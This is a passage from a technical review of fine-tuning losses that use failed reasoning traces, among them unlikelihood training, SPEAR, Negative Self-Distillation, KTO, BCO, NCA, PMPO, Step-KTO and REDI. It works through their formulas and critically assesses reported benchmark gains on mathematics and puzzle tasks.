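Suppose the model gives each token of a failed trace a probability of 0.95. A 60-token trace then has a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, and its penalty has a weight of 0.048 before multiplying by α. A 500-token trace has a probability and weight of about 7 × 10⁻¹², so UFT on such traces is in practice the same as SFT. With a per-token probability of 0.95, the weight falls below 1% once a trace is longer than about 90 tokens. For a 500-token trace to get the same weight as the 60-token trace, the model would need to give its typical token a probability of 0.994.

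The weight depends as much on the model's confidence as on the trace's length. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a 60-token trace has a probability of 0.55 and a weight of 1.2, slightly more than SFT gives a correct trace. The weight falls to 0.007 at 500 tokens and about 10⁻²² at 5,000. A solution to Game of 24 takes three operations, which fit into a few dozen tokens, so the penalty can have a substantial effect there, but traces for competition problems can run to thousands of tokens.

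A token-level penalty instead gives a token with a probability of 0.95 a weight of 19 regardless of the trace's length, about 400 times the weight on the 60-token trace above. Two implementations of "unlikelihood" could therefore differ by orders of magnitude in the strength of their penalties, and an α that suits one would be far too small or far too large for the other. The equation that Ni and colleagues give applies the penalty to the whole sequence.

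One compromise is to replace p with its geometric mean per token, π(y|x)^(1/|y|), as SimPO does with average log-probabilities. In the example this mean is 0.95 for both traces, so the loss is about 3 for each. The weight on ∇log π(y|x) becomes 19/|y|, which is 0.32 for the short trace and 0.04 for the long one, so neither weight vanishes. Ni and colleagues leave length normalisation to future work, so we can learn little from their results about whether UFT helps on long reasoning.

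### The Countdown and Game of 24 experiments

Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B, on Countdown and Game of 24. They compared SFT, SimPO, CPO-SimPO and UFT, with three or four random seeds for each setting. Some training traces were ordinary samples, in which the model writes one solution from start to finish. Others came from search methods, which explore several partial solutions and keep the promising ones. The table gives the 7B model's accuracy on Countdown with greedy decoding, after training on a mixture of sampled and search-generated traces.

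| Training loss | What it trains on | Accuracy (%) | Difference from SFT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Correct traces | 55.4 | – |
| SimPO | Matched pairs | 0.0 | −55.4 |
| CPO-SimPO | Matched pairs | 50.6 | −4.8 |
| UFT | All correct and failed traces | 57.4 | +2.0 |

UFT beat SFT by about 1.5 points on average. CPO-SimPO, a paired loss with an SFT term, averaged 3.5 points below SFT for models trained on Countdown. For models trained on Game of 24, it averaged 1.2 points above SFT, roughly as well as UFT did.

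The choice of training data mattered far more than the choice of loss. Replacing ordinary samples with search-generated traces raised accuracy on Countdown from 33.5% to 57.1%. This 23.6-point gain is about sixteen times UFT's average. A plausible reason is that search finds correct traces for more problems. It turns many problems like C into problems like D, and the model can learn much more from even one correct trace than from a list of failures. The trained model also no longer needs search at test time. Ni and colleagues report that it improves on test-time search by around 23%, with inference 180 times faster.

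For someone with a fixed budget, the comparison suggests looking for correct traces to unsolved problems before turning to the failed ones. Any search also produces failed traces, so collecting them takes no extra work, and using them may still be worthwhile for a gain of a point or two.

### Is the gain over SFT real?

A gap of 1.5 points is small for an experiment of this size. With n seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages is the run-to-run standard deviation times √(2/n). A 1.5-point difference is therefore at least twice its standard error only if that standard deviation is no more than about 1.1 points with four seeds, or about 0.9 with three. Fine-tuned models often vary by more than that.

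More seeds would not remove the error from the choice of test problems. The Game of 24 test set has 100 problems, so a difference of 1.5 points is one or two problems. Testing both models on the same problems reduces the noise, because only problems that one model solves and the other doesn't contribute to it. But if one run of SFT and one of UFT differ on 10 problems, the standard error of the difference is still about 3 points.

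The better evidence is Ni and colleagues' report that UFT consistently outperformed both SFT and the preference-based losses across model sizes, puzzles and sources of data. A difference too small to establish in any one setting is more credible when it has the same sign in many, although these settings are not independent trials because they share test problems and base models. On this evidence, I think UFT probably has a small positive effect on these two puzzles, but the size of the effect is poorly known.

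### Why CPO-SimPO fell below SFT on Countdown

Pairing discarded too few correct traces to explain why CPO-SimPO scored below SFT. Losing failed traces cannot explain it either, because SFT uses none. That loss could explain why CPO-SimPO did worse than UFT, but a method that keeps the correct traces and some of the failed ones should score below SFT only if the failed ones do harm.

The harm more likely comes from the comparison term, which had the same oversized default margin as the SimPO runs. A sweep over the margin would test this. Without one, the table compares UFT with two badly configured methods, and the 6.8-point gap between UFT and CPO-SimPO is weak evidence that unpaired losses beat paired ones. The comparison with SFT doesn't have this problem.

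The experiment does not include KTO, the best-known loss for unpaired labels. KTO needs a reference model, while the four tested losses do not. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether UFT's gain comes from the unlikelihood penalty in particular or whether any stable way of using unpaired failures would produce it.

### Fine-tuning can damage tree search

A model that writes good solutions in one pass may still perform poorly in tree search, where the model generates several possible next steps, a scoring rule selects the promising ones, and the model continues from those. Ni and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a higher learning rate damaged the model's tree-search ability, while a lower learning rate largely preserved it.

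One likely cause is that fine-tuning on finished solutions concentrates probability on a few continuations, so a search produces repeated proposals and gains nothing from the duplicates. Large updates may also weaken the model's ability to follow the prompts used in search, since none of the training traces contain them. In either case, accuracy with greedy decoding would not reveal the damage, because greedy decoding picks only the most likely token at each step. Performance under sampling or search therefore needs to be measured separately.

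### Penalising only the confident end of a failed trace

Two methods from 2026 go back to penalising single tokens, which avoids the problem with long traces. But a verifier labels a whole trace, and most tokens in a failed trace are harmless, so these methods need a rule for choosing which tokens to penalise.

*Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPEAR, which picks the tokens by position and confidence. SPEAR is a method for federated learning, where many devices each train a copy of the model on private data and a server averages the results. The model answers a question, and the only feedback is whether the answer was satisfactory. If it wasn't, the model gets a hint that doesn't reveal the answer and tries again, up to twice. SPEAR adds a successful answer to the correct set, attached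 to the original question without the hint. It adds a failed first attempt to the failed set, with a weight of 1 if a later attempt succeeded and 0.5 if none did, so it keeps even failures that have no correct partner.

The loss is the SFT loss on the correct traces plus a penalty of −log(1 − p) on some tokens of the failed traces, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The penalty applies only to tokens that are among the last τ in the trace and have p above a threshold μ, so it disappears once training pushes p below μ.

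Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how far the loss separates correct tokens from penalised ones, and say that the guarantee strengthens as μ rises above one half. The proof assumes that every penalised token still has a probability above μ. The strongest form of the guarantee also requires the loss to approach zero, but it cannot, because each such token adds at least log[1/(1 − μ)] to the penalty before weighting. With that minimum included, the margin guaranteed by the bound is at most log(1/μ) for μ above one half, and this limit shrinks as μ rises. In the experiments, low values of μ did tend to work better.

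Their main comparison includes the relevant baseline, which uses the same feedback loop with SFT on satisfactory answers and no penalty. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds.

| Test set | Llama3.2-3B, SFT (%) | Llama3.2-3B, SPEAR (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, SPEAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 68.0 | 69.2 | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.6 | 86.7 | 76.1 | 80.7 |
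| MathMCQA (mathematics) | 48.6 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 49.5 | 65.8 | 50.5 | 66.1 |

SPEAR gained about 7 points on average with each model, several times UFT's gain on the puzzles. More than half of that comes from StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores about 50%. SFT appears to have collapsed there. The two models' SFT averages are 49.49% and 50.51%, which add up to exactly 100%, and both have a spread of 1.76 points. These figures are consistent with each SFT run giving the same answer to every question, with some runs always answering "yes" and others always "no". Without StrategyQA, SPEAR's average gain is just under 4 points for each model. The largest remaining gain, 8.1 points for Llama on MathMCQA, is over a baseline whose runs varied by almost 10 points.

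Penalising final tokens is also more useful when the answer comes from a fixed list. When a yes-or-no answer is wrong, the other one is right, so penalising "yes" on a failed trace amounts to training on "no". If a model has begun to answer "yes" to everything, every failure therefore trains it towards "no", while SFT on its successes only reinforces "yes". A failure rules out one of the four options in a four-way multiple-choice question, but very little in a problem with an open-ended numerical answer.

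Changing the threshold μ from 0.1 to 0.9 mostly had little effect. The one exception was Qwen on ARC-Challenge, which scored 77.3% at μ = 0.1 and 63.2% at μ = 0.5. The three runs at 0.5 had a spread of almost 22 points, so at least one must have failed badly. Selecting tokens evidently doesn't make the penalty safe in every run.

### Finding the flawed tokens without labels

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, choose tokens by asking which ones a careless reasoner would favour. Their method, NSD, uses no verifier labels. The model first writes a solution, then writes an instruction for that problem designed to bring out bad reasoning. Two frozen copies of the starting model read the solution. One sees only the problem, and the other, the negative teacher, also sees the bad instruction. For each token, the gate is

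G = max(0, π_neg − π_ref)

where π_neg and π_ref are the probabilities that the negative teacher and the ordinary copy give that token. If the bad instruction makes a token more likely, NSD penalises it in proportion to the increase. If not, the gate is zero.

The penalty on a token to which the trained model gives probability p is G/(2 − p), which is G times the logistic function of the unlikelihood loss. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a hasty "therefore" from 0.2 to 0.6. The gate G is then 0.4, and if p is 0.2, the penalty is 0.22. A comma whose probability rises from 0.985 to 0.990 has a gate of only 0.005. NSD also changes which tokens get the largest gradients. Under plain unlikelihood, the gradient on a token's logit has size p, so it is largest for the tokens with the highest probability, such as punctuation. Under NSD, its size is Gp(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which for a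 given G peaks at p = 2/3 and falls to zero as p approaches 1.

A further term, with a weight of 0.01, keeps the model near its starting point. Without it, training became unstable and the gate stopped working properly around step 120.

Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on the problems of the MATH dataset, without the answers, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7B model, 7.5 for the 4B model (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 6.0 for the 8B model. Most of the improvement was on harder problems. The 4B model went from 23.8% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 71.2% to 73.1% on MATH-500. Three other self-training methods, one of which used the correct solutions, gained at most 1.9 points at any size.

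It is less clear that the gains come from unlearning flawed reasoning. The method still performed competitively when Pei and colleagues replaced the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, which are unlikely to help identify the errors in a particular solution. The gate is also less selective than its purpose suggests. When Pei and colleagues divided tokens into task tokens and style tokens, even the best version of the gate gave the average style token 2.6 times the weight of the average task token.

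More frequent self-checking may also explain the higher scores. Words such as "Wait", which mark a pause to reconsider, rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per response in the 4B model. The main tests ran Qwen3 with its long "thinking" mode switched off, so a method that restores some of that behaviour could raise scores without teaching the model anything about particular mistakes. However, NSD also beat the other methods with thinking switched on, which suggests that self-checking doesn't fully explain its advantage.

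NSD has no SFT baseline, so its gains cannot be compared with those of UFT or SPEAR. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same Qwen3 models on their own verified solutions to the same MATH problems, with and without a gated penalty on their failed solutions.

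## KTO and related losses that judge each trace against a reference model

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also learns from labelled traces one at a time. It weights every trace by how far training has already moved its probability from the reference model's, whereas unlikelihood fine-tuning weights a failed trace by its current probability. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and react less to further changes the farther outcomes are from that point.

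### The KTO loss step by step

The loss starts from the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model:

r = log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

At the start of training, r is 0 for every trace. An r of 5 means the trace has become about 150 times as likely.

KTO compares r with a baseline, z₀. Ideally z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of traces that the trained model writes. Sampling those traces at every step would be slow, so *KTO* estimates z₀ from the traces already in the batch. It pairs each trace with a problem other than its own and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replacing a negative average with 0. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2, then z₀ is 2. Using the original pairs would give a poor estimate, because the dataset includes those traces for being especially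 good or bad answers to their own problems.

The loss then gives each trace a value v, using the logistic function σ:

v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a correct trace

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a failed trace

L_KTO(θ) = E[λ − v]

The weight λ is λ_D for correct traces and λ_U for failed ones. A trace's value increases as r rises above the baseline if the trace is correct, or as r falls below it if the trace failed. The table shows four cases with β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights set to 1. The gradient factor in the last column is σ(1 − σ).

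| Trace | Log-ratio r | Value v | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, now more likely | +5 | 0.574 | 0.245 |
| Failed, now less likely | −5 | 0.668 | 0.222 |
| Correct, now far less likely | −48 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Failed, now far more likely | +52 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training does not differentiate through z₀, so the baseline affects how strongly each trace counts but not the direction of its update. If training makes all mathematical text more likely, whatever the problem, z₀ rises along with r and the correct traces gain no value.

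In reasoning work, KTO often follows SFT on the same correct traces. The estimate of z₀ then soon approaches zero, and *KTO* suggests fixing it at 0 to save computation. When the earlier SFT used different data, fixing z₀ at 0 lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5% to 49.5%.

### Why the gradient fades

A training step raises the log-probability of a correct trace with weight λ_D β σ(1 − σ) and lowers that of a failed trace with weight λ_U β σ(1 − σ). The factor σ(1 − σ) peaks at 0.25 when r equals z₀ and falls towards zero on both sides. The weight is therefore small for traces the model has already learned, as in DPO, but also for traces whose r has moved far in the wrong direction. The correct trace at −48 in the table gets less than 3% of the maximum weight, whereas a DPO pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin gets nearly full weight.

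This can protect the model from a verifier's mistakes. A correct solution that the verifier rejects probably resembles the solutions it accepts, so training on the accepted ones tends to raise the rejected solution's log-ratio, which weakens the penalty on it. But the penalty also weakens for a wrong solution that keeps becoming more likely, so KTO stops correcting the error just as the model grows more confident in it. *KTO* acknowledges this risk of underfitting and recommends a lower β and more epochs.

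Every trace starts at r = 0 with the full factor of 0.25, so the protection comes late. This includes a correct trace from problem D, which the model rarely solves, because r measures the change in a trace's probability and not the probability itself. For the same average rise in log-probability per token, the fading begins sooner in longer traces. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, an average rise of 0.05 per token brings r to 50.

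In the chat-trained models that *KTO* tested, this S-shaped value function worked better than two alternatives. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, which keeps nearly full weight on traces that have moved the wrong way, cut GSM8K accuracy from 53.5% to 42.5%. Using r − z₀ as the value removes the fading and amounts to gradient ascent on the failed traces. This change cut accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 6.1%.

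### Correcting for unequal class sizes

If failed traces outnumber correct ones, equal weights let the failures dominate the loss. With n_D correct and n_U failed traces, *KTO* recommends choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

The four-problem batch has 12 correct and 20 failed traces, so with λ_U = 1 the rule puts λ_D between 1.67 and 2.5. With 400 failed traces for each correct one, the upper end of Ni and colleagues' range, λ_D would be between 400 and 600, and a few correct traces would get very large weights. The rule is empirical, and the best ratio was 4:3 on one mixture of chat data and 1:1 on another.

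These weights balance the two classes but not the problems within each class. In the four-problem batch, reweighted KTO still mostly raises the probability of solutions to the easy problem A and lowers that of solutions to the hard problems C and D. The model may therefore be learning, in part, which problems are hard.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, address this imbalance between problems. Their method, BCO, treats the scaled log-ratio s = βr as the output of a classifier that separates good traces from bad:

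L_BCO(θ) = −E₊[log σ(s − δ)] − E₋[w(x) log σ(δ − s)]

Without δ and w, this is ordinary binary cross-entropy, which Jung and colleagues prove is an upper bound on the DPO loss for matched pairs. For a pair with scores s⁺ and s⁻, the DPO loss is log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)), and the cross-entropy adds two positive terms, exp(−s⁺) and exp(s⁻), inside the logarithm. Subtracting a shift δ from both scores changes only these two terms, whose sum is smallest when δ is midway between the scores. If s⁺ = 1.5 and s⁻ = 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.31, and choosing δ = 1 lowers the bound from 1.18 to 0.95. In training, δ is a moving average of the midpoint between the two classes' mean scores.

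The bound holds only if the correct and failed traces come from the same distribution of problems. BCO therefore weights each failed trace by w(x), which is how common its problem is among the correct traces relative to the failed ones. A small classifier estimates w(x) from the text of the problem. In the four-problem batch, the exact weights would be 1 for problem B, 0.24 for D and 0 for C. BCO can run on unmatched data, but exact weights would discard the failures on unsolved problems, as pairing does. An imperfect classifier would keep some of them at a reduced weight.

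BCO also lacks KTO's tolerance for mislabelled traces. A trace labelled correct that scores 5 below δ has a weight of 0.993 in BCO, compared with 0.007 in KTO for a trace equally far below the baseline.

### Noise Contrastive Alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, start from a different classification task. A trace comes either from the reference model or from an ideal model that favours high rewards, and the trained model must tell which. For a matched pair, the resulting loss, NCA, is

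L_NCA(θ) = −log σ(s⁺) − ½ log σ(−s⁺) − ½ log σ(−s⁻)

The correct trace appears in two terms, one that raises its likelihood and one that lowers it. They balance at s⁺ = log 2, which for β = 0.1 makes the trace about 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Above that point, the loss lowers the trace's likelihood. If the trace becomes less likely than it was at the start, the loss pushes its likelihood up more strongly. DPO doesn't push the correct trace's likelihood back toward a set level in this way.

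NCA can use any number of traces per problem, but it needs several because it sets each trace's upward weight by comparing its reward with those of the other traces for the same problem. When all eight rewards are the same, as in problem A (all 1) and problem C (all 0), the upward and downward weights are equal and the loss is lowest when every trace keeps its original probability. With verifier labels, NCA therefore improves the model only on problems with mixed results.

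### Preference optimisation as probabilistic inference

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive a loss that can use correct traces, failed traces or both. They use expectation–maximisation to maximise the probability that the model's output succeeds, alternating between finding the best target distribution and fitting the model to it. With labels of 0 and 1, the fitting step is SFT on the correct traces.

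They then rewrite that objective in terms of failures. The correct traces are all the traces minus the failed ones, so for traces sampled from the reference model, with s(y) = 1 for a success,

E[s(y) log π] = E[log π] − E[(1 − s(y)) log π]

The term E[log π] is SFT on everything the reference model writes. Up to a constant, it equals minus the divergence KL(π_ref‖π), which needs no labels. Combining both forms gives the PMPO loss:

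L_PMPO(θ) = −α E₊[log π(y|x)] + (1 − α) E₋[log π(y|x)] + β KL(π_ref‖π)

Setting α = 1 leaves only the correct traces, and setting α = 0 leaves only the failed ones. Here β weights the divergence, which is different from its role in KTO.

The derivation shows why training on failures alone requires the divergence term, since without it there is nothing to subtract the failures from. It also shows how large β must be. Suppose a fraction f of the traces for a problem fail and α = 0. The rewritten objective matches SFT on the correct traces when β = 1/f, which is 1.6 for problem B. With β = 2, the ideal solution raises the success rate on B from 37.5% to 75%. Below 1.6, the loss has no minimum, and training can keep lowering the probability of the failed traces indefinitely. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' control experiments, training on failures alone did need a β above 1, while training on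 successes alone was insensitive to β.

On problem C, where f is 1, the ideal solution for any β above 1 is the reference model. With a finite sample, PMPO still shifts probability from the sampled failures to unsampled traces, but the loss does not favour the correct ones among them.

| Loss | Accepts a single trace per problem? | Failures on a problem the model never solves |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Yes | Full weight at first |
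| BCO | Yes | Little or no weight |
| NCA | No | Kept near their original probability |
| PMPO | Yes | Used, with a strong enough divergence term |

### Early results on reasoning: GSM8K and Eurus

KTO's best-known reasoning result comes from training on chat data. In *KTO*, a 7B chat model scored 39.0% on GSM8K before training on general preference data, 40.0% after training with DPO and 53.5% after training with KTO. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one of the two replies to each prompt. The starting model had been fine-tuned with SFT on a different chat dataset, so the 14.5-point gain combines the effects of the new good and bad replies. Meng and colleagues found a similar gain on one Mistral model and a small loss on another.

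Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, built UltraInteract, a dataset of 86,000 mathematics, coding and logic problems with 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Many of the pairs come from multi-turn attempts, in which the model gets feedback on a wrong solution and tries again. The team fine-tuned two base models on the correct solutions to make the Eurus models, then trained these further with DPO, KTO or NCA. The table shows the models' average scores for each type of test.

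| Model and training | Five mathematics tests (%) | Three coding tests (%) | Multi-turn mathematics (%) | All 12 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 54.2 | 44.9 | 28.4 | 46.5 |
| 7B, DPO | 52.5 | 37.0 | 32.4 | 44.5 |
| 7B, KTO | 55.6 | 44.5 | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| 7B, NCA | 56.0 | 43.4 | 38.7 | 48.1 |
| 70B, SFT | 60.3 | 61.0 | 40.4 | 57.1 |
| 70B, KTO | 62.7 | 57.0 | 49.8 | 58.4 |
| 70B, NCA | 63.4 | 61.5 | 39.6 | 59.0 |

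The 70B model has no DPO score because its DPO run failed, with the log-ratios falling without limit.

KTO and NCA improved on SFT on all five mathematics tests at both 7B and 70B, by an average of 1.4 to 3.1 points. On coding, they mostly brought no gain, and the 70B model lost 4 points with KTO. Two multi-turn tests account for about 70% of KTO's overall gain at 7B. As Yuan and colleagues point out, the SFT models were trained on only single-turn data from UltraInteract, so some of that gain comes from the data rather than the loss. The KTO, NCA and DPO runs also included 340,000 general chat pairs that the SFT runs did not.

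Yuan and colleagues attribute DPO's poor results to the log-ratios of the correct solutions, which fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under KTO and NCA. They argue that this matters more in reasoning than in chat because a problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. *KTO* attributes the method's advantage over DPO partly to noise in human preferences, and predicts that DPO will do better when the labels are clean and consistent. Verifier labels are much more consistent than human preferences, yet DPO still did worse, so the falling probability of correct solutions is the more plausible explanation here.

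Chen and colleagues also trained two models on UltraInteract, and the gain from NCA depended heavily on the starting point. NCA raised the average score of a 7B model that had undergone SFT only on chat data from 24.5% to 35.7%. It raised Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model that had already undergone SFT on UltraInteract's correct solutions, only from 56.3% to 57.9%. Most of the 7B model's 11-point gain therefore probably came from seeing the correct solutions for the first time. Training the larger model with DPO instead of NCA lowered its score to 50.1%.

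### Step-KTO: adding labels for individual steps

To spare the sound steps in failed traces, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, add a label for each step. A 70B language model, given the reference solution, judges whether each step is right. For a step s_h, the log-ratio covers only the tokens of that step:

r(x, s_h) = log [π(s_h|x, earlier steps)/π_ref(s_h|x, earlier steps)]

The method applies the KTO value function to this log-ratio, with a separate baseline and weights for this term, and adds the result to the ordinary KTO loss for the whole trace. Suppose the two losses have equal weight on each step and a failed trace goes wrong at its fourth step. At the start of training, the whole-trace loss pushes down the probability of every step. The step loss pushes the first three steps up by the same amount, so they don't change, and pushes the fourth down, which doubles the penalty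 on it. In a correct trace with a faulty step, the two losses cancel on that step, so the model does not learn to imitate it.

Lin and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a first round of SFT. In each later round, the current model wrote eight solutions to each training problem. They dropped problems the model solved every time and added the dataset's own solution to those it never solved. IRPO, from Pang and colleagues, adds an SFT term to DPO. The table shows greedy accuracy after rounds one, two and three.

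| Method | MATH-500 (%) | AMC23 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.4 | 35.0 | 3.3 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 55.0, 54.0, 53.8 | 30.0, 22.5, 30.0 | 10.0, 3.3, 10.0 |
| SimPO (one round only) | 55.8 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| IRPO | 58.2, 57.2, 55.4 | 35.0, 32.5, 35.0 | 10.0, 6.7, 6.7 |
| KTO | 56.2, 59.4, 60.6 | 32.5, 35.5, 35.0 | 6.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| Step-KTO | 59.4, 63.6, 63.2 | 22.5, 40.0, 47.5 | 13.3, 13.3, 16.7 |

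Of these tests, only MATH-500 is large enough to separate the methods. AMC23, from another American mathematics competition, has 40 problems, so each is worth 2.5 points and the 35.5 must be a misprint. On AIME 2024, KTO leads rejection-sampling fine-tuning by two problems in round three.

On MATH-500, KTO beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning of an 8B model by 1.2 points after one round and 6.8 after three, because KTO kept improving while rejection-sampling fine-tuning got worse. The 6.8-point gap is 34 of the 500 problems. If the two models' results differed on 150 problems, the gap's standard error would be about 2.4 points, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it. Variation between training runs, which Lin and colleagues do not report, might explain part of it. On two 70B models trained for one round, KTO led by 0.8 and 1.2 points, consistent with the 8B model's first-round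 result. If the pattern holds, failed traces help most when the model keeps producing new ones.

Step-KTO finished 2.6 points (13 problems) above KTO on MATH-500, but it also used a much larger model's judgement of every step. Labels on the final answer alone brought most of the improvement in reasoning quality, even though step labels are meant for that purpose. In the starting model, 27.3% of the solutions with right answers contained a faulty step, according to another language model. After three rounds, this fell to 21.1% with KTO and 19.9% with Step-KTO.

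Lin and colleagues' SimPO result provides little evidence about the method because they set β = 0.1, the same unsuitably low value that Ni and colleagues used.

### Evidence on truly unmatched labels

Neither of these reasoning experiments tests KTO on unpaired traces. UltraInteract consists of pairs, and Lin and colleagues sampled at most two pairs per problem to keep the comparison with paired losses fair, although they note that KTO does not need balanced data. *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to label imbalance, but uses it to make reasoning models more factual rather than better at solving problems.

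The closest test, by Jung and colleagues, used chat data. They took good replies mainly from one type of prompt and bad replies mainly from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both. When that share was only 25%, KTO made a 1.6B model worse than SFT did on the type of prompt that supplied the bad replies. BCO with problem matching stayed above SFT throughout. In reasoning data, most failures come from hard problems, so KTO on unmatched traces could weaken a model on the problems where it most needs to improve. A direct test would train KTO on all the traces from a mathematics dataset, then on only those from problems with mixed results, and compare accuracy on easy and hard problems separately.

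Abdolmaleki and colleagues report a more favourable result from robotics, using data with one action per situation, labelled good or bad. Imitating all the recorded behaviour earned a robot arm an average reward of 24 on a block-stacking task. Adding only the loss on good actions raised it to 26, adding only the loss on bad actions raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. They built the dataset to contain many bad episodes and few labelled good ones, so the effect is probably larger than it would be on other data. Their language-model experiments used chat prompts and no mathematics.

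### What the reference model costs

*KTO* does not report how much memory its reference model uses, but a rough estimate is possible. Full fine-tuning with Adam takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, and a frozen reference copy adds 2. For a 7B model, the copy adds 14 GB to 112 GB, an increase of about an eighth before counting memory for the traces. This fits the reduction of about 10% that Meng and colleagues measured when they removed the reference model from DPO.

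The increase in training time can be larger. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so an SFT step takes about as long as three forward passes. KTO adds a forward pass through the reference model, and estimating z₀ adds two more because the mismatched traces run through both models. A full KTO step therefore takes up to twice as long as an SFT step on the same traces, or a third longer if z₀ is fixed at 0.

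Much of the reference model's overhead is avoidable. The reference model never changes, so on a fixed dataset one pass before training can store its log-probability for every trace, and the model need not stay in memory. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, also removes the need for a second copy, because switching off the added matrices restores the starting model. In *KTO*, an 8B model trained with LoRA scored 60.0% on GSM8K, compared with 60.2% for full fine-tuning. Removing the reference model from the loss reduced accuracy more, to 47.5% on GSM8K, 6 points below standard KTO, and made the method more sensitive to the choice of λ_D.

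## Weighted log-likelihood: raising correct traces and lowering failed ones

The simplest contrastive objective has neither a reference model nor a logistic function. It raises the average log-probability per token of correct traces and lowers that of failed ones, with a constant α to weight the failures:

L(θ) = −E₊[(1/|y|) log π(y|x)] + α E₋[(1/|y|) log π(y|x)]

The first term is SFT with a correction for length, and the second is gradient ascent on the failed traces. With α = 0 only the SFT term remains, and with α = 1 both kinds of trace count equally. A failed trace of 10,000 tokens carries as much weight as one of 100 tokens, whereas the unlikelihood penalty on the longer trace would be practically zero. The drawback is that the second term, like all gradient ascent, has no lower bound.

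### The small-β limit of SimPO

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, derived this loss from SimPO. (They are a different team from the one behind CPO.) Let R be the average log-probability per token of the correct trace minus that of the failed one. A SimPO step moves the parameters in the direction

βw ∇R, with w = σ(γ − βR)

The factor w shrinks as the gap R grows. As β approaches zero, βR vanishes and w approaches the constant σ(γ). The learning rate can absorb constant factors, so the update direction becomes ∇R, the same as for the loss above with α = 1. The table shows how w changes with the gap.

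| Gap R | w with β = 2, γ = 1 | w with β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | w as β → 0, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

DPO has a similar limit, but with total log-probabilities instead of averages. The reference model drops out because its log-probabilities do not depend on θ.

In SimPO, the weight w is the only part of the update that depends on both traces in a pair. If w is held constant, the loss becomes a sum of separate terms, each of which needs only one trace and its label. Pairing then affects only which traces go into the dataset.

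### The REDI experiment

Xu and colleagues call the loss with α below 1 Reinforcement Distillation, or REDI. They tested it on traces from a public collection of mathematics problems attempted by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that served as the teacher. The failed traces therefore contain the teacher's mistakes rather than those of the model being trained. The teacher kept trying each problem until it succeeded, so the data contain no problems like C, which has only failures.

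A trace counted as correct only if a rule-based verifier and a language-model judge both accepted it, and as failed otherwise. This rule keeps the correct set clean, but the failed set includes any right answers that either of them wrongly rejected.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B first went through three epochs of SFT on about 78,000 correct traces, then one epoch of training on about 53,000 triplets, each with a problem, a correct trace and a failed trace. Only the failed traces were new in the second stage, since the correct ones all came from the first. The table shows pass@1 over 16 samples per problem after the second stage. The average also includes AMC23 and Minerva, two further sets of mathematics and science problems.

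| Second stage | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | Average of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three epochs of SFT) | 76.7 | 18.1 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 24.6 | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| SimPO | 81.1 | 24.8 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| Symmetric loss (α = 1) | 81.7 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 47.7 |
| REDI (α = 0.8) | 81.7 | 27.3 | 43.4 | 48.3 |

All four losses added more than 5 points to the average, and they finished within 1.1 points of each other. The standard errors of the averages are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the 0.6-point gap between REDI and the symmetric loss could easily be noise. Those errors cover only the randomness in sampling answers. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty, and each method appears to have been trained only once per setting. Xu and colleagues also tuned some methods more than others, trying 11 combinations of β and learning rate for DPO but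 only two configurations for SimPO.

REDI also improved two other models. The five-benchmark average rose from 28.0% to 32.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 62.5% to 65.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### How much of the gain comes from the failed traces

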